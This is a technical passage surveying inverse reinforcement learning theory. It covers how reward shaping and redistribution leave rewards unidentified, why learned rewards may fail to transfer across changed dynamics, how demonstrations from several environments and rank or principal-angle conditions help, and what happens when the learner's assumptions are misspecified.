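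$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$, the second adds $\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)$, and eventually only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. For action values, $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

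Shaping was meant to speed up learning by giving an agent hints along the way. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Basing the shaping reward on a potential function prevents this, because moving away from the goal subtracts as much reward as moving closer added.

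A good shaping potential approximates the optimal values, so it contains information about the dynamics. In a grid world where each attempted move succeeds 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. That information does no harm when a designer adds the potential to a known reward. But an inverse reinforcement learner infers only the sum, so it cannot separate the shaping from the original reward.

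In the extreme case, the potential equals the optimal value function. The average shaped reward for an action is then its advantage, which is its value minus the value of the best action in the same state. The best action gets 0 and every other action gets less, so this reward is little more than a record of what to do in the old environment. Fu and colleagues describe such a reward as heavily entangled with the dynamics.

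The two rooms show the danger when the original dynamics are restored, so that the episode ends after one step in either room. The learned reward could be 9 for taking action $a$, 0 for taking $b$, −9 in room A and 0 in room B, which is the true reward shaped with a potential of 10 on A and 0 elsewhere. The dynamics then change so that $a$ leads to B and $b$ leads to A.

| Situation | Value under the true reward | Value under the learned reward |
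|---|---|---|
| Training, $a$ leads to A | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 |
| Training, $b$ leads to B | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped, $a$ leads to B | 0 | 9 |
| Swapped, $b$ leads to A | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 × (−9) = −8.1 |

In training, each action has the same value under both rewards, so even a demonstrator who sometimes errs would behave identically under either. After the swap, the best choice is $b$, but an agent with the learned reward confidently picks $a$, because it estimates that $a$ is better by 17.1 when $b$ is actually better by 0.9.

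A smaller potential would have been harmless here. With a potential of $k$ on A, the learned reward is $0.9k$ for action $a$ and $1-k$ in room A. After the swap, the agent still chooses correctly as long as $k$ is below one half.

The general rule is similar. The learned reward pays for the next state's potential *on average under the old dynamics* $P$, while harmless shaping in the new environment would use the new dynamics $P'$. The difference is

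$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-P'(s'\mid s,a)\big)\Phi(s')$$

If $\eta$ is again the largest total change in the transition probabilities for any state and action, this error is at most $\gamma\eta/2$ times the gap between the highest and lowest potential. The resulting loss of true reward is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\eta\,(\max\Phi-\min\Phi)}{1-\gamma}$$

When the potential is the old value function and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, this becomes $\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$, the same as the earlier bound on the error of outdated values. A reward with the old values built into it is out of date in much the same way as an agent's cached predictions. An agent can correct its predictions by learning the new dynamics, but that would not change the reward.

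### What each kind of data determines

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains with different kinds of data. It treats a data source as a function that takes the true reward and returns the data a learner would have after unlimited observation. Two rewards are indistinguishable if the function returns the same data for both. The data are good enough for some purpose, such as finding an optimal policy, if indistinguishable rewards always lead to the same result.

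The results cover a noisily optimal demonstrator, who takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$, where $A(s,a)$ is the action's advantage and a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors. For two actions in the same state, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is $\beta$ times the difference in their values. A learner that knows $\beta$ can therefore calculate how much better one action is than the other, but it learns nothing about the state's overall value, which is the potential.

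| Data, in unlimited quantity | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Action values of a known policy | S′-redistribution (defined below) |
| Policy of a noisily optimal demonstrator | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Policy that takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons between segments of paths | Rewards of impossible transitions |
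| Noisy comparisons between whole paths | Potential shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons between segments of paths | At least the scale of the reward and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, much more |

In comparisons, a judge sees two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. If the judge never errs, the answers reveal only the order. Errors also reveal the size of the difference, provided that the judge errs more often when the two are close.

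The table assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy. If the learner sees only the paths that an optimal demonstrator takes, the rewards in states off those paths can vary greatly, as long as they are too low to make entering those states attractive. The learner therefore gets no warning about an outcome like C, which the demonstrator never meets.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution both preserve the ranking of policies under the training dynamics, so a learner can pick any of the remaining rewards and still find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues note one exception, where noiseless comparisons between segments may not be enough to find an optimal policy.

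### S′-redistribution and the transfer theorem

S′-redistribution, named after the next state $s'$, is any change to the reward that keeps its average over next states the same:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,r'(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,r(s,a,s')\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

If an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either outcome gives the same expected reward as 3 for X and −1 for Y. Transitions with probability zero don't affect the expected reward, so their rewards can take any value.

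Action values depend on the reward only through this average, and so does the behaviour of a demonstrator who acts on those values. But the average uses the training dynamics, and Skalse and colleagues prove that it can change by any amount under other dynamics. For any true reward, training dynamics $P$, new dynamics $P'$ and target numbers $L(s,a)$, there is a reward that is indistinguishable from the true one in training but has an average of exactly $L(s,a)$ in the new environment, for every state and action where $P$ and $P'$ differ.

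The proof uses only two linear equations for each such state and action, one to fix the average reward under $P$ and one to set it under $P'$. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. Suppose that in training an action leads to X or Y with probability 0.5 each, and both have a true reward of 1. In the new environment, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Learned rewards of −54 for X and 56 for Y average to the correct value of 1 in training, but to −10 in the new environment.

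The theorem applies to any data computable from action values, including all the demonstrator policies in the table. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, strengthen the conclusion. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Even if the dynamics change only slightly in a single state, some pairs of rewards that fit the same demonstrations are at, or arbitrarily near, the maximum distance in the new environment.

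They illustrate this with a grid on slippery ground, where an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. One reward might give 1 for any of the three rightward moves and −1 for any of the three leftward ones. Another might give −1 for a straight move right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On slippery ground, trying to go right yields an average of 1 under both rewards. On dry ground, where the agent always moves straight, going right yields 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, so agents maximizing the two rewards walk in opposite directions.

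These theorems put no limit on the size of the rewards, which matters most when the change in dynamics is small. If the ground were slippery only one per cent of the time, the diagonals would need a reward of 299 to produce the same reversal. In the example with X and Y, a shift from 0.5 to 0.51 would require rewards of −549 and 551. If a learner knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10, and the total shift in probability is 0.02, the average reward for an action can be wrong by at most 0.4. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for all rewards, but a learner that keeps its rewards small is fairly well protected against small changes. When the change is large, as when the ground dries, modest rewards are enough to cause a complete reversal.

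The theorem does not apply to comparisons between path segments, because the judge sees which next state followed. These comparisons determine the reward of each transition that was possible in training, not just the average. If the new dynamics only change how likely these transitions are, the learned reward remains correct. It can still be wrong for transitions that were impossible in training, and the result also depends on the judge erring in exactly the assumed way.

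Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the discount factor. Suppose an agent can go to a goal directly or through an intermediate state, and shaping raises the reward for entering that state by 90 and lowers the reward for leaving it by 100. At $\gamma=0.9$ the two changes cancel, because the agent leaves one step later and the −100 is discounted to −90. A learner that plans with $\gamma=0.95$ discounts it only to −95, so it undervalues the detour by 5. With larger shaping terms, this error could outweigh all the true rewards.

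### Restricting the reward to states

As Skalse and colleagues point out, the transfer theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it cannot be redistributed across next states, so action values determine it exactly. Behaviour still leaves the potential $\Phi$ undetermined. Skalse and Abate show that shaping is still possible in the form $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which depends on the training dynamics $P$. The learned reward in the swapped-rooms example was of this kind, since it gave 9 for action $a$ wherever the action led.

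In an environment with ten states and four actions, a noisily optimal demonstrator's policy has three independent probabilities per state, or 30 in total.

| The reward depends on | Numbers to learn | Determined by behaviour | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| State, action and next state | 400 | 30 | 370 |
| State and action | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| State only | 10 | At most 9 | At least 1 |

Of the 370 undetermined numbers in the top row, 360 come from S′-redistribution and 10 from the potential. If the reward depends only on the state, the learner has more observations than unknowns, and in favourable cases the only remaining ambiguity is a constant added to every state's reward.

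Fu and colleagues addressed the ambiguity problem by restricting rewards to functions of the state alone. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns a true reward $r(s)$ and a learned reward $r'(s)$. It assumes that the two rewards' action values in training differ only by some function $f(s)$ of the state, which holds when they produce the same noisily optimal policy. It also assumes that every pair of states is linked, either directly, because the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, or through a chain of such links. Under these assumptions, the learned reward is disentangled from all dynamics, meaning that it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward in any environment.

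The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which gives

$$r'(s)-r(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)f(s')-f(s)$$

The left side does not depend on the action, so the average of $f$ over next states must be the same for every action. If each action has only one possible outcome, $f$ must have the same value at all states the agent can reach in one step from $s$. The links extend this equality to all states, so $f$ is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

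This argument has a gap when outcomes are uncertain, because equal averages don't imply that $f$ is equal for every next state. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and each action leads to either state with probability one half. The states are linked, but the actions are interchangeable, so behaviour gives no information about the reward. A learner could swap the rewards of the two states without violating any of the theorem's assumptions. The conclusion holds if the actions differ enough, meaning that the differences between their next-state probabilities, collected over all states, include $|S|-1$ linearly independent ones.

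The requirement that states be linked also matters. In the original environment with the two rooms, a noisily optimal demonstrator reveals that A is worth 1 more than B, but rewards of 11 and 10 fit as well as 1 and 0. No state leads both to a room and to the end of the episode, so the demonstrations don't determine the rooms' rewards relative to the zero reward that follows. If the agent learns 11 and 10 and the door of B then sticks as before, $b$ is worth 16.4 under the learned reward and $a$ only 9.9, so the agent makes the wrong choice. An option to quit at the start would link the rooms to the end state, because the demonstrator's choices would then show how much each room is worth compared with ending the episode.

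A later paper, *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020), learns a state-only reward from the distribution of states that an expert visits. It cites Theorem 5.1 to support its claim that this reward matches the true one up to a constant and works under different dynamics, so the claim depends on the theorem's conditions.

### Must a transferable reward be state-only?

In Theorem 5.2, Fu and colleagues claim the converse, that a reward disentangled from all dynamics can depend only on the state. Taken literally, this is false. Shaping with the actual next state gives the reward $r(s)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, which depends on the next state as well as the current one. The shaping terms cancel along every path the agent might take, except for the initial $-\Phi(s)$, so the value of every action in a state falls by the same $\Phi(s)$ and the ranking of actions is unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove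 this for all transition functions.

In the two-room example, suppose the learned reward is 9 for *entering room A*, by any action, and −9 in room A. In training, this is indistinguishable from giving 9 for action $a$. After the swap, $a$ is worth 0 and $b$ is worth 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, the same as under the true reward.

The proof of Theorem 5.2 does not cover rewards that depend on the actual next state, because it relies on a single counterexample in which the reward depends on the state and the action. An agent moves back and forth between a central state and one of two outer states. Returning from one outer state gives a reward of 1, and returning from the other gives −1. The altered reward gives these amounts when the agent leaves the centre, according to the action it takes. If the two actions then swap destinations, the agent keeps visiting the outer state whose return gives −1, so this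 action-dependent reward fails to transfer.

A narrower claim still holds. If the true reward depends only on the state, then a learned reward of the form $r'(s,a)$, which doesn't depend on the next state, can be disentangled from all dynamics only if it doesn't depend on the action either. The proof uses dynamics in which all actions in a state lead to the same next state. These actions are equally good under the true reward, so they must also be equally good under a disentangled reward. Since they lead to the same next state, this is possible only if $r'$ gives the same reward for each of them.

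Fu and colleagues' practical advice to restrict the reward to states also still holds. A learner whose reward may depend on the next state could assign 9 to entering A, which transfers, or 9 to taking $a$, which doesn't, and the demonstrations don't distinguish between them. Restricting the reward to states excludes both. Their algorithm adds a separate shaping term that uses the actual next state, so the state-only part doesn't have to include the shaping.

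### If the true reward depends on actions

Restricting the learned reward to a function of the state is safe only if the true reward depends on the state alone. Many plausible rewards also depend on the action, because actions can use energy, cause pain or break a rule regardless of where they lead. A state-only reward can penalise such an action only by lowering the reward of the states that follow it.

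Suppose both rooms are worth nothing to the demonstrator, but action $b$ means climbing the stairs, which carries a penalty of 0.9. The demonstrator prefers $a$ by 0.9, just as if room A were worth 1 and the stairs carried no penalty. A learner restricted to state-only rewards will conclude that A is worth 1 more than B. When the destinations swap, its agent climbs the stairs to reach A and incurs the 0.9 penalty, whereas the demonstrator would have stayed with $a$.

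Here the learner attributes the penalty for an action to a room, whereas in the earlier failure it attributed the reward for being in a room to an action. The training data are identical in both cases, so no learning method could get both right from these data alone. Choosing what the reward may depend on therefore means making an assumption about the demonstrator, and that assumption determines which of the two errors the learner risks.

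One can always turn an action-dependent reward into a state-only one by adding states, such as "has just climbed the stairs". Skalse and colleagues warn that this formal equivalence may not help a learner, since its data may not include the added states. To record them, whoever collects the data must already suspect that climbing the stairs matters.

In larger environments, the learner may be able to tell from the demonstrations that the reward doesn't depend only on the state. With ten states and four actions, a state-only reward has only 10 unknowns to fit 30 observed numbers, so a demonstrator who cares about actions will usually behave in a way that no such reward can match. With only two rooms, a state-only reward always fits, so the learner would have to watch the two demonstrators again after the swap to tell them apart. The one who values room A would then change to $b$, while the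 one who dislikes stairs would keep choosing $a$.

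## Learning one reward from several environments

As in the swapped rooms example, watching the same demonstrator in a second environment can reveal things about the reward that unlimited watching in the first would not. How much it reveals depends on which changes to the reward would leave the demonstrator's behavior the same in both environments.

### Where the ambiguities overlap

For a reward $r(s,a)$ and a demonstrator who errs in a known way, behaviour under dynamics $P$ leaves only potential shaping open, which changes the reward by

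$$d(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for any potential $\Phi$. These undetectable changes form a subspace $U_P$ with one dimension per state. A learner that watches the demonstrator under both $P$ and $P'$ can confuse two rewards only if their difference lies in both $U_P$ and $U_{P'}$. Because the formula contains the dynamics, the two subspaces generally differ, and only their intersection remains. It always includes the constants, since adding the same number to every reward changes no preference between policies.

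In the two-room example, a potential of $k$ on room A raises the reward for action $a$ by $0.9k$ and lowers the reward in room A by $k$. After the swap, the reward in room A still falls by $k$, but the reward for action $b$ rises by $0.9k$ instead. Unless $k$ is zero, the change is detectable in at least one environment, so the learner can tell whether the demonstrator likes the room or dislikes the stairs.

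However, a potential of $k$ on *both* rooms raises the reward for both actions by $0.9k$ and lowers the reward in both rooms by $k$, however the destinations are arranged. The two environments therefore don't determine how much the rooms are worth compared with ending the episode, so the sticking door could still mislead the agent. A third environment with an option to quit at the start would also determine this.

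In the earlier example with ten states and four actions, one environment determined 30 of the 40 numbers in a reward that depends only on state and action. A second, sufficiently different environment can determine the rest, except for the constant. If the reward also depends on the next state, the learner needs at least 13 environments to determine everything except harmless shaping with the actual next state.

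### The rank condition

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse than what the person would have done, the person is surprised and demonstrates the optimal policy. The agent tries to cause as few surprises as possible. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can learn the reward up to a constant. If an adversary chooses them, the agent may never learn the whole reward, but the number of surprises is still bounded.

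A simple test of whether two given environments are enough comes from Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a theorem in a 2021 paper by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. Take the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ and guess any value $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward then fits both:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

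Here $\lambda$ is the weight that the demonstrator gives to randomness. Demonstrations of the same reward under $P'$ give a second formula, with a second set of unknown values. Setting the two formulas equal produces one linear equation for each state and action, with $2|S|$ unknowns in total. Cao and colleagues proved that the equations determine the reward up to a constant if the environments are "value-distinguishing", a property that is hard to check directly. Rolland and colleagues showed that it is equivalent to

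$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma P_{a_1} & I-\gamma P'_{a_1}\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma P_{a_n} & I-\gamma P'_{a_n}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1$$

where $P_a$ is the transition matrix for action $a$. The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, and its rank falls short of that number by the dimension of $U_P\cap U_{P'}$, so the condition holds exactly when only the constants remain. The original and swapped rooms, with a start and an end state, give a rank of 5 when the condition requires 7.

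Randomly drawn environments usually meet the rank condition. In 100 random draws with 18 states and five actions, Rolland and colleagues always found the required rank of 35. Two demonstrators in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently. For this to work, the differences between the actions' transition matrices must have rank $|S|-1$, the same condition under which one demonstrator's behaviour determines a state-only reward.

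Some ambiguities in the reward remain no matter how many environments are used. Rolland and colleagues prove this for exogenous variables, such as the weather, which the agent can't influence. A demonstrator who loves rain can't make it rain, so a bonus for rainy days never affects their choices. Leaving this bonus out of the learned reward does no harm in a new environment unless the agent there can influence the weather.

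Transfer therefore doesn't always require full identification. A reward learned under both $P$ and $P'$ is guaranteed to give an optimal policy under some third dynamics $P''$ exactly when $U_P\cap U_{P'}$ lies inside $U_{P''}$, meaning a demonstrator in the third environment would reveal nothing new. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. The wind is exogenous, so the reward stayed ambiguous however many demonstrators they added. But after four demonstrators with different wind patterns, more demonstrators added no information, and the learned reward produced an optimal policy under a new pattern.

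### A reward with the wrong sign

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. From a finite number of demonstrations, the learner can only find a reward that makes every demonstrator nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which this difference determines whether the learned reward transfers.

There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and agents also receive a bonus for randomness.

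| Environment | Probability that the next state is 0 |
|---|---|
| First demonstrator | 0.75 |
| Second demonstrator | 0.25, plus $\beta$ after action 0 in state 0 |
| New environment | 1 after action 0 in state 0, otherwise 0 |

Suppose the learner infers a reward of −1 in state 1, the reverse of the true reward. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so the demonstrator chooses at random and the wrong reward fits perfectly. In the second, action 0 makes the agent slightly more likely to stay in state 0. With $\beta=0.01$, the demonstrator picks action 1 in state 0 about 50.2 per cent of the time, while the wrong reward predicts 49.8 per cent. The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero, but here the learner would need to see roughly 50,000 choices in state 0 for this gap to reach two standard errors.

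In the new environment, action 1 takes the agent from state 0 to state 1 for good. An agent with the true reward takes this step with a probability of about 0.79 each time, and an agent with the learned reward with a probability of about 0.04. Averaged over the two starting states, the learned reward loses about 4.81 of a possible 16.2, where both figures include the bonus for randomness. The loss comes entirely from episodes that start in state 0. (The transition formula printed in the paper for the new environment differs from the one in the table and would give a loss of only about 1.1. The stated 4.81 matches the table.)

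### Principal angles

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how differently the subspaces are oriented. The first principal angle between $U_P$ and $U_{P'}$ is the smallest angle between a vector in one and a vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one available at right angles to the vectors already chosen:

$$\cos\theta_i=\max_{v\in U_P,\ w\in U_{P'}} v^\top w\quad\text{with } \|v\|=\|w\|=1,\ v\perp v_j,\ w\perp w_j\ \text{for } j<i$$

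Both subspaces contain the constants, so the first angle is always zero and the rank condition amounts to $\theta_2>0$. In the example above, $\sin\theta_2$ is at most proportional to $\beta$, even though the probability of moving to state 0 is 0.75 for one demonstrator and about 0.25 for the other. A shift in probability that is the same for every state and action leaves the subspace unchanged, so the second demonstrator adds almost no information about the reward.

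A small angle magnifies errors. For example, suppose two lines in a plane cross at the true reward at an angle $\theta$, and the learned reward lies within a distance $\bar\varepsilon$ of each line. The learned reward can still be as far as $\bar\varepsilon/\sin(\theta/2)$ from the true reward, which is $1.4\,\bar\varepsilon$ at a right angle and about $115\,\bar\varepsilon$ at one degree.

The guarantee for two demonstrators follows from this picture. If both are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, the reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to *any* dynamics with

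$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

The constant $\eta$ depends on how strongly the objective favours randomness, and $\sigma$ on how clearly the demonstrators' behaviour responds to changes in the reward. For two states, two actions, rewards up to 1, $\gamma=0.9$ and a bonus for randomness with weight 1, the multiplier on $\hat\varepsilon$ exceeds $10^{15}$ even at the best possible angle. It grows as demonstrators become less random, because rare errors give little information about how bad each error would be.

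In practice, a larger second angle still seems to improve transfer, as predicted. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned a reward from demonstrators in two versions of a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. They then tested it in a version with a south wind and in another with the actions relabelled. A stronger wind made the second angle larger, and transfer to both test environments improved.

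With only one demonstrator, acting under $P^0$, they guarantee transfer to similar dynamics $P$, with a loss of at most

$$\varepsilon_P=\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big(\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\ D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(P^0,P)\Big)$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between two rewards that the learner considers possible and $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle. More data reduce only the term with $\hat\varepsilon$. The other term is small if the transition probabilities have barely changed and the learner rules out extreme rewards, which agrees with the protection that bounded rewards gave against small changes earlier.

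### Choosing where to watch

Collecting demonstrations can be harder than changing the environment. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily alter an object's friction or mass, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which of a fixed set of environments to observe the demonstrator in next.

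For each environment $P$, their method computes a matrix $\mathcal H_P$ that measures how strongly the best policy responds to a small change of the reward in each direction. Directions with no response are the undetectable ones. The sum of these matrices over all past rounds, $\mathcal H_k$, is the information that the learner has after $k$ rounds. The information gain of $P$ is the largest ratio of what $P$ offers to what the learner already has:

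$$g_k(P)=\max_v\frac{v^\top\mathcal H_P\,v}{v^\top\mathcal H_k\,v}$$

where $v$ ranges over the directions that the available environments can reveal. Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss of true reward in $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment in the set. The environment with the largest gain is therefore the one where the current reward might fail worst, and the learner asks for the next demonstration there. The matrices depend on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know, so it first cycles through all the environments until it has a usable estimate.

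After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the loss in any environment $P$, inside or outside the set, is at most of the order

$$\underbrace{\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{n\,m}}_{\text{shrinks with data}}+\underbrace{g_\perp(P)\,B^2}_{\text{transfer bias}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of reward directions that the available environments reveal between them, $d_\star$ is a related number that also reflects noise in the demonstrations, and $B$ limits the size of the reward weights. The quantity $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly the best behaviour in $P$ depends on directions that *none* of the available environments reveals. Doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the first term and leaves the bias as it was. Only a new kind of environment can reduce the bias. If a learner can watch the two-room demonstrator only with the original and the swapped destinations,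 the environment with the sticking door has a bias of this kind.

#### Tests on unseen dynamics

Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states and five actions. Each training set contained ten environments with deterministic dynamics. In "uniformly diverse" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two environments, while in "arbitrarily diverse" sets some pairs were much more alike than others. After learning a reward from 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each, they optimised a policy for that reward in each of 1,000 unseen environments with random dynamics and recorded the worst loss.

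They compared actively choosing environments with cycling through them, a 2024 method by Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis that also chooses environments, and learning a reward in one environment. They also tested three methods that imitate the demonstrator. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions in one environment. GAIL also uses one environment, but trains the imitator until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. RIME trains a single policy on demonstrations from several environments.

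| Method | Loss × 100, uniformly diverse | Loss × 100, arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Method of Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
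| RIME, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse on unseen dynamics than plain copying, by 24.36 to 20.01 in the arbitrarily diverse sets and by 18.18 to 15.05 in the uniformly diverse ones. This counts against the idea that a reward automatically transfers better than a policy. A likely reason is that optimising a learned reward favours whatever that reward overvalues, whereas a copied policy only repeats choices that made sense in some environment.

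Variety alone brought nearly all the improvement in the uniformly diverse sets, where cycling reached 3.15 and active choice 2.86. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, cycling barely beat copying, and the learner had to choose actively to get down to 12.63. It mostly chose environments that resembled many others, along with the most isolated one. The variant that chose actively from the start did best in both cases, but the guarantee covers only the variant that cycles first.

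The second principal angle predicted transfer poorly. Rewards learned from the uniformly diverse sets transferred better, even though the angle averaged 0.03 radians in those sets and 0.57 in the others. A large angle is sufficient for good transfer, given enough data, but evidently not necessary. The losses are also small compared with the roughly 8 that a policy acting at random would collect from the bonus for randomness alone.

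#### Why unsolvable mazes helped

In a second test, the learner chose among 100 mazes on a grid of 49 cells. The demonstrator earned a reward by waiting at any of three goals. When the learner chose actively from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. Walls cut off all the goals in about a third of the mazes, and the learner often picked these.

A maze with no reachable goal is informative if the rest of it is open. The demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that it values all the reachable cells equally. In an easy maze, it soon reaches a goal and waits there, so the learner finds out little about how it values the other cells. Those values matter when a new layout forces the agent to choose among them.

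### One source and one known target

A learner that knows which environment it will act in doesn't need a reward that works in every environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies the case with demonstrations from one source environment and recorded transitions, without rewards, from one target environment. Demonstrations from a single source leave one number per state undetermined in the reward. The paper settles these numbers by assumption, for example by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, such as giving a patient no treatment.

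Accurate estimation doesn't correct a wrong anchor. Suppose a learner in the two-room example assumes that action $a$ always has a reward of 0, even in room A. It then infers a penalty of 0.9 on action $b$ to explain the demonstrator's preference. After the swap, its agent still picks $a$ and ends up in room B.

With a correct anchor, the learner could estimate the reward first and then plan with it in the target environment, but any mismatch left over from fitting the source equations would carry over directly into the target reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of that mismatch. Errors in the estimated source transitions still affect both methods.

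The bound on the lost reward shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many transitions from both environments. The bound also holds only if the source data covers the states and actions that the best target policy would use. If that policy can lead to an outcome like C, which is missing from the source data, the bound doesn't apply.

Hao and colleagues tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. With 2,500 source episodes, solving the equations together cut the mean squared error of the state values from 83.38 to 6.74. The lost reward fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so most of the corrected error had little effect on the choice of treatment.

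### What the learner must know beforehand

All these results concern small environments with a finite number of states, at most 400 in the experiments. The learner must also know the transition probabilities or estimate them well. Rolland and colleagues warn that small estimation errors can change the rank of a matrix, and they give a stricter test that allows for such errors. The method of Villin and colleagues must repeatedly find an optimal policy for each environment, which takes a lot of computation in larger problems.

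Known features can make the reward much easier to identify. Rolland and colleagues show this in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates on its own. If the reward can take any form, the rank is 552 but the condition requires 799, so the two demonstrators leave much of the reward undetermined. If the learner knows that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same demonstrators determine it exactly. Villin and colleagues also assume known features, but their experiments used a separate feature for every state and action, so no relevant feature could be missing. This approach is impossible when there are too many states to list.

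The demonstrator must also be of a known type, with a known degree of randomness and a policy suited to each environment. Villin and colleagues allow small departures from these assumptions, but the departures add an error that more demonstrations don't remove.

Finally, the demonstrator has to pursue the same reward everywhere. Someone who climbs the stairs at work for the exercise but takes the lift on holiday has no single reward over rooms and actions. A learner that combined both sets of demonstrations would still try to fit one, unless its state description included whether the person was on holiday.

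## When the learner's assumptions are wrong

So far the learner has had a correct model of how the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward, and its only difficulty was that several rewards fit those choices. If the model is wrong, the learner can fit every observation and still infer a false reward, and more data will only make it more confident in that reward.

Suppose a demonstrator is deciding whether to cross an icy bridge. Reaching the far side is worth 1, falling carries a penalty of 5, and staying put is worth 0. The demonstrator believes that one crossing in ten ends in a fall, and so values crossing at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The actual rate is three in ten, which makes crossing worth 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8. A learner that knows the actual rate, and assumes the demonstrator does too, solves $0.7-0.3x=0.4$ for the penalty $x$ and concludes that it is only 1. Its agent crosses this bridge,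 and would also cross one where four crossings in ten end in a fall, for an average true reward of −1.4. The demonstrator would stay put at both bridges if they knew the actual rates.

### Robustness and the distance between rewards

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat the learner's assumption as a function $f$ that turns a reward into the policy a demonstrator with that reward would follow. The real demonstrator follows another function, $g$. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner observes the policy $g(R^*)$ and settles on some reward $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$. The assumption $f$ is $\varepsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if, for all pairs of rewards,

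$$f(R_1)=g(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ d(R_1,R_2)\le\varepsilon$$

where $d$ is a distance between rewards. Further conditions demand the same accuracy when the assumption is true, and exclude demonstrators whose behaviour $f$ could never produce.

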